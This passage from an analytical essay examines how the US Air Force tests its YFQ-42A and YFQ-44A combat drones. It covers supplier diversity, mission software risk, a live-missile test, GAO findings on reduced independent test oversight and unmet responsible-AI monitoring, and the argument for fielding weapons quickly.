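| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance of seeing it in 43 test flights | Failures expected in 10,000 service flights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 flights | 66% | 250 |
| 1,000 flights | 4% | 10 |
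| 10,000 flights | 0.4% | 1 |

Accepting more risk in the first weeks of testing reduces later risk from faults like the one in the first row. For the other two rows, the testers need many more flights or another kind of evidence. If the service fields the aircraft before it has either, it will have accepted the test risk and still face the operational risk. Helfrich's argument is therefore sound about the crash, but it does not show when there has been enough testing.

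Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, reports that the Air Force announced contracts for both companies on 17 June, only 27 days after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. An early contract does not by itself breach good practice, because the American military usually carries out operational tests with aircraft from a small first production run and so has to order some before those tests are complete. Keeping that run small limits the number of aircraft that would need modifying if the tests revealed another fault.

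### The second supplier

Anduril's YFQ-44A kept flying while YFQ-42A flights were paused. Airmen from an experimental unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, operated it on several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base to work out how to deploy and maintain such aircraft in a contested area. Helfrich credited the "multi-vendor approach" with keeping the programme on schedule.

This is heterogeneous redundancy at the level of the fleet. A fault in General Atomics' autopilot can ground one type without grounding the other, if the two companies have not made the same mistake. This redundancy could not protect the aircraft that crashed, because an aircraft of the other design could not take over its controls. Flights by the YFQ-44A also provide almost no evidence about whether the YFQ-42A's new software is correct.

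Mission software could reduce the diversity again. Scanlon reports that six companies will compete to supply the software that flies the aircraft. If the Air Force loads one company's product on both types, a fault in how it recognises targets or responds to jamming would affect the whole fleet, although the airframes have nothing in common. If it allows any of the six products on either type, there are 12 combinations to assess, and an update to one type's autopilot affects six of them.

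General Atomics advertises that its modular design allows rapid integration of mission software. Reassessment can be nearly as rapid only if the autopilot enforces its limits whatever the mission software commands, and the assurance evidence shows that it does. An electronically compatible module may still issue commands that the autopilot's designers never considered. Nogueira and colleagues' experiment with AI-written programs is also a reason for caution about treating the number of suppliers as a measure of diversity. If several of the six build on similar models or train on the same simulator, their products may fail on the same inputs.

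### Exercises and a live missile

In the autumn the tests became more like operations. In September 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) previewed the CCA drones' first large exercise, Emerald Flag, which would test how they work with crewed aircraft. Exercises like this can reveal problems between systems that each work properly alone. Such problems contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

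By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly and that the aircraft stays under control as its weight and balance suddenly change, which is relevant after the April crash. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 150 kilograms, and the autopilot has to account for its loss immediately.

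A digital target provides much weaker evidence about identification. Engineers know what the target is because they created it, and the aircraft does not have to distinguish it from an airliner, a friendly jet with a broken transponder or a decoy. Starting with a digital target is sensible because it endangers nobody, but supporting the claim that the aircraft attacks only lawful targets requires trials in which targets are hard to identify and the enemy has tried to make them so.

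### What is not public

The public record of the CCA's assurance consists mostly of press releases and interviews. General Atomics and the Air Force do not appear to have published the accident review, the tests that cleared the new software, or an assurance case for either aircraft. Several questions remain open as a result:

- Why did ground tests and simulations miss the error in weight and centre of gravity?
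- How many test flights or simulated ones did the corrected autopilot need before the authorities accepted it?
- Which independent guard, if any, can override the mission software, and does it share sensors with that software?
- What does the aircraft do if it loses its radio link after receiving permission to attack?
- Has the Air Force classed the CCA as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, or has it requested a senior review?

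Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew which sensor the guard relied on, or how the aircraft behaves without a radio link, would know what to jam. The usual solution is for people with security clearance and no stake in the programme to examine the evidence on the public's behalf. But the company that sells the YFQ-42A and the Air Force, which wants it soon, jointly conducted the review that returned it to flight. Three recent reports by GAO, the congressional audit office, examined how much independent scrutiny American weapons receive more generally.

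### What the auditors found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product. The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and for software include some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and for its fast-track route, which together account for most of its weapons spending, largely do not.

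GAO's auditors found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, compared with about ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems that testers discover. GAO says the tests usually reveal that the original plan was too optimistic, and that finding this out earlier would save time. It was not asking for slower or heavier testing. By this reasoning, the YFQ-42A's early flights were good practice.

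Commercial experience only partly applies to weapons, though. Leading companies release a first version with just enough features to be useful, then improve it. That works for a delivery app, but even the first version of a weapon needs the guard that stops it from leaving its area. A digital twin also reflects its builders' assumptions. If the twin of the YFQ-42A had contained the same miscalculation as the aircraft's autopilot, simulated flights would not have revealed the error.

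The Pentagon and the services to which GAO addressed its 13 recommendations accepted seven in full and five in part. The Navy rejected one, on formal agreements with users about feedback during tests. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and most had target dates between the end of 2026 and January 2028. In November 2025, Hegseth issued a memorandum on faster purchasing that, among other things, directed the Pentagon to reduce test oversight.

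GAO's second report, from June 2026, concerns that oversight. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent test office, which under Directive 3000.09 sets standards for testing changes to autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the findings:

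| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in the office | 126 authorised, before May 2025 | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on its oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Fast-track efforts on the list | | 15 of about 110 in February 2026 |

The list shrank by about a third and the civilian staff by almost two-thirds. Staff told GAO that they had become responsible for more programmes, often outside their own field, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The office needs that expertise to judge whether a drone will keep working when an enemy jams it. The reorganisation also closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

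The figure of 15 out of 110 does not mean that the other 95 or so are untested, because the law does not explicitly put fast-track efforts under the office and the services have their own test organisations. Some programmes left the longer list because they had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a fielded weapon that had gone wrong because of the cuts. It made no formal recommendations to the Pentagon, and suggested that Congress consider adding the fast-track programmes to the office's legal mandate. Hegseth's memorandum ordering the cuts projected savings of $300 million a year and promised greater efficiency.

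The third report, of October 2026, covered AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten projects, out of more than 300 in the department, including systems that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

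Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are also not binding, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out. But Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be monitored after fielding. If any of those three projects falls under the directive, its managers should already be planning the monitoring, because data that isn't recorded at the time cannot be recovered later.

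The office that could advise them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and to define more clearly who is responsible for oversight. By 22 October it had done neither and, according to the report, was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

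### The case for fielding quickly

Hegseth acknowledges that moving quickly carries risks. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he argued that for national security the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In an earlier speech, he described the trade-off in the same terms as Helfrich: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

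Delay kills people in war. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud struck. When a pilot has to fly a mission because the drone meant for it is still being tested, the risk to the pilot appears in no safety case. An enemy that updates its jammers every month will also defeat a force that needs a year to approve each response. For this reason, Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to demonstrate that they can reprogram a weapon quickly.

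These arguments support flying early, correcting faults quickly and buying in small batches much more than they support having fewer independent testers. Accepting test crashes in the desert lowers a service's operational risk only if somebody works out what the crashes show about the weapon and can keep it out of combat if it isn't fit for use. Before the Dhahran attack, the Army had the data it needed, but nobody used it to work out how long a battery could safely run.

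The test office's oversight also looks cheap next to the drone budget. The Air Force has requested about $1.4 billion to develop CCA drones in fiscal year 2027 and nearly $1 billion to buy them, according to Breaking Defense. In fiscal year 2024, the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, less than 0.5% of the combined CCA request.
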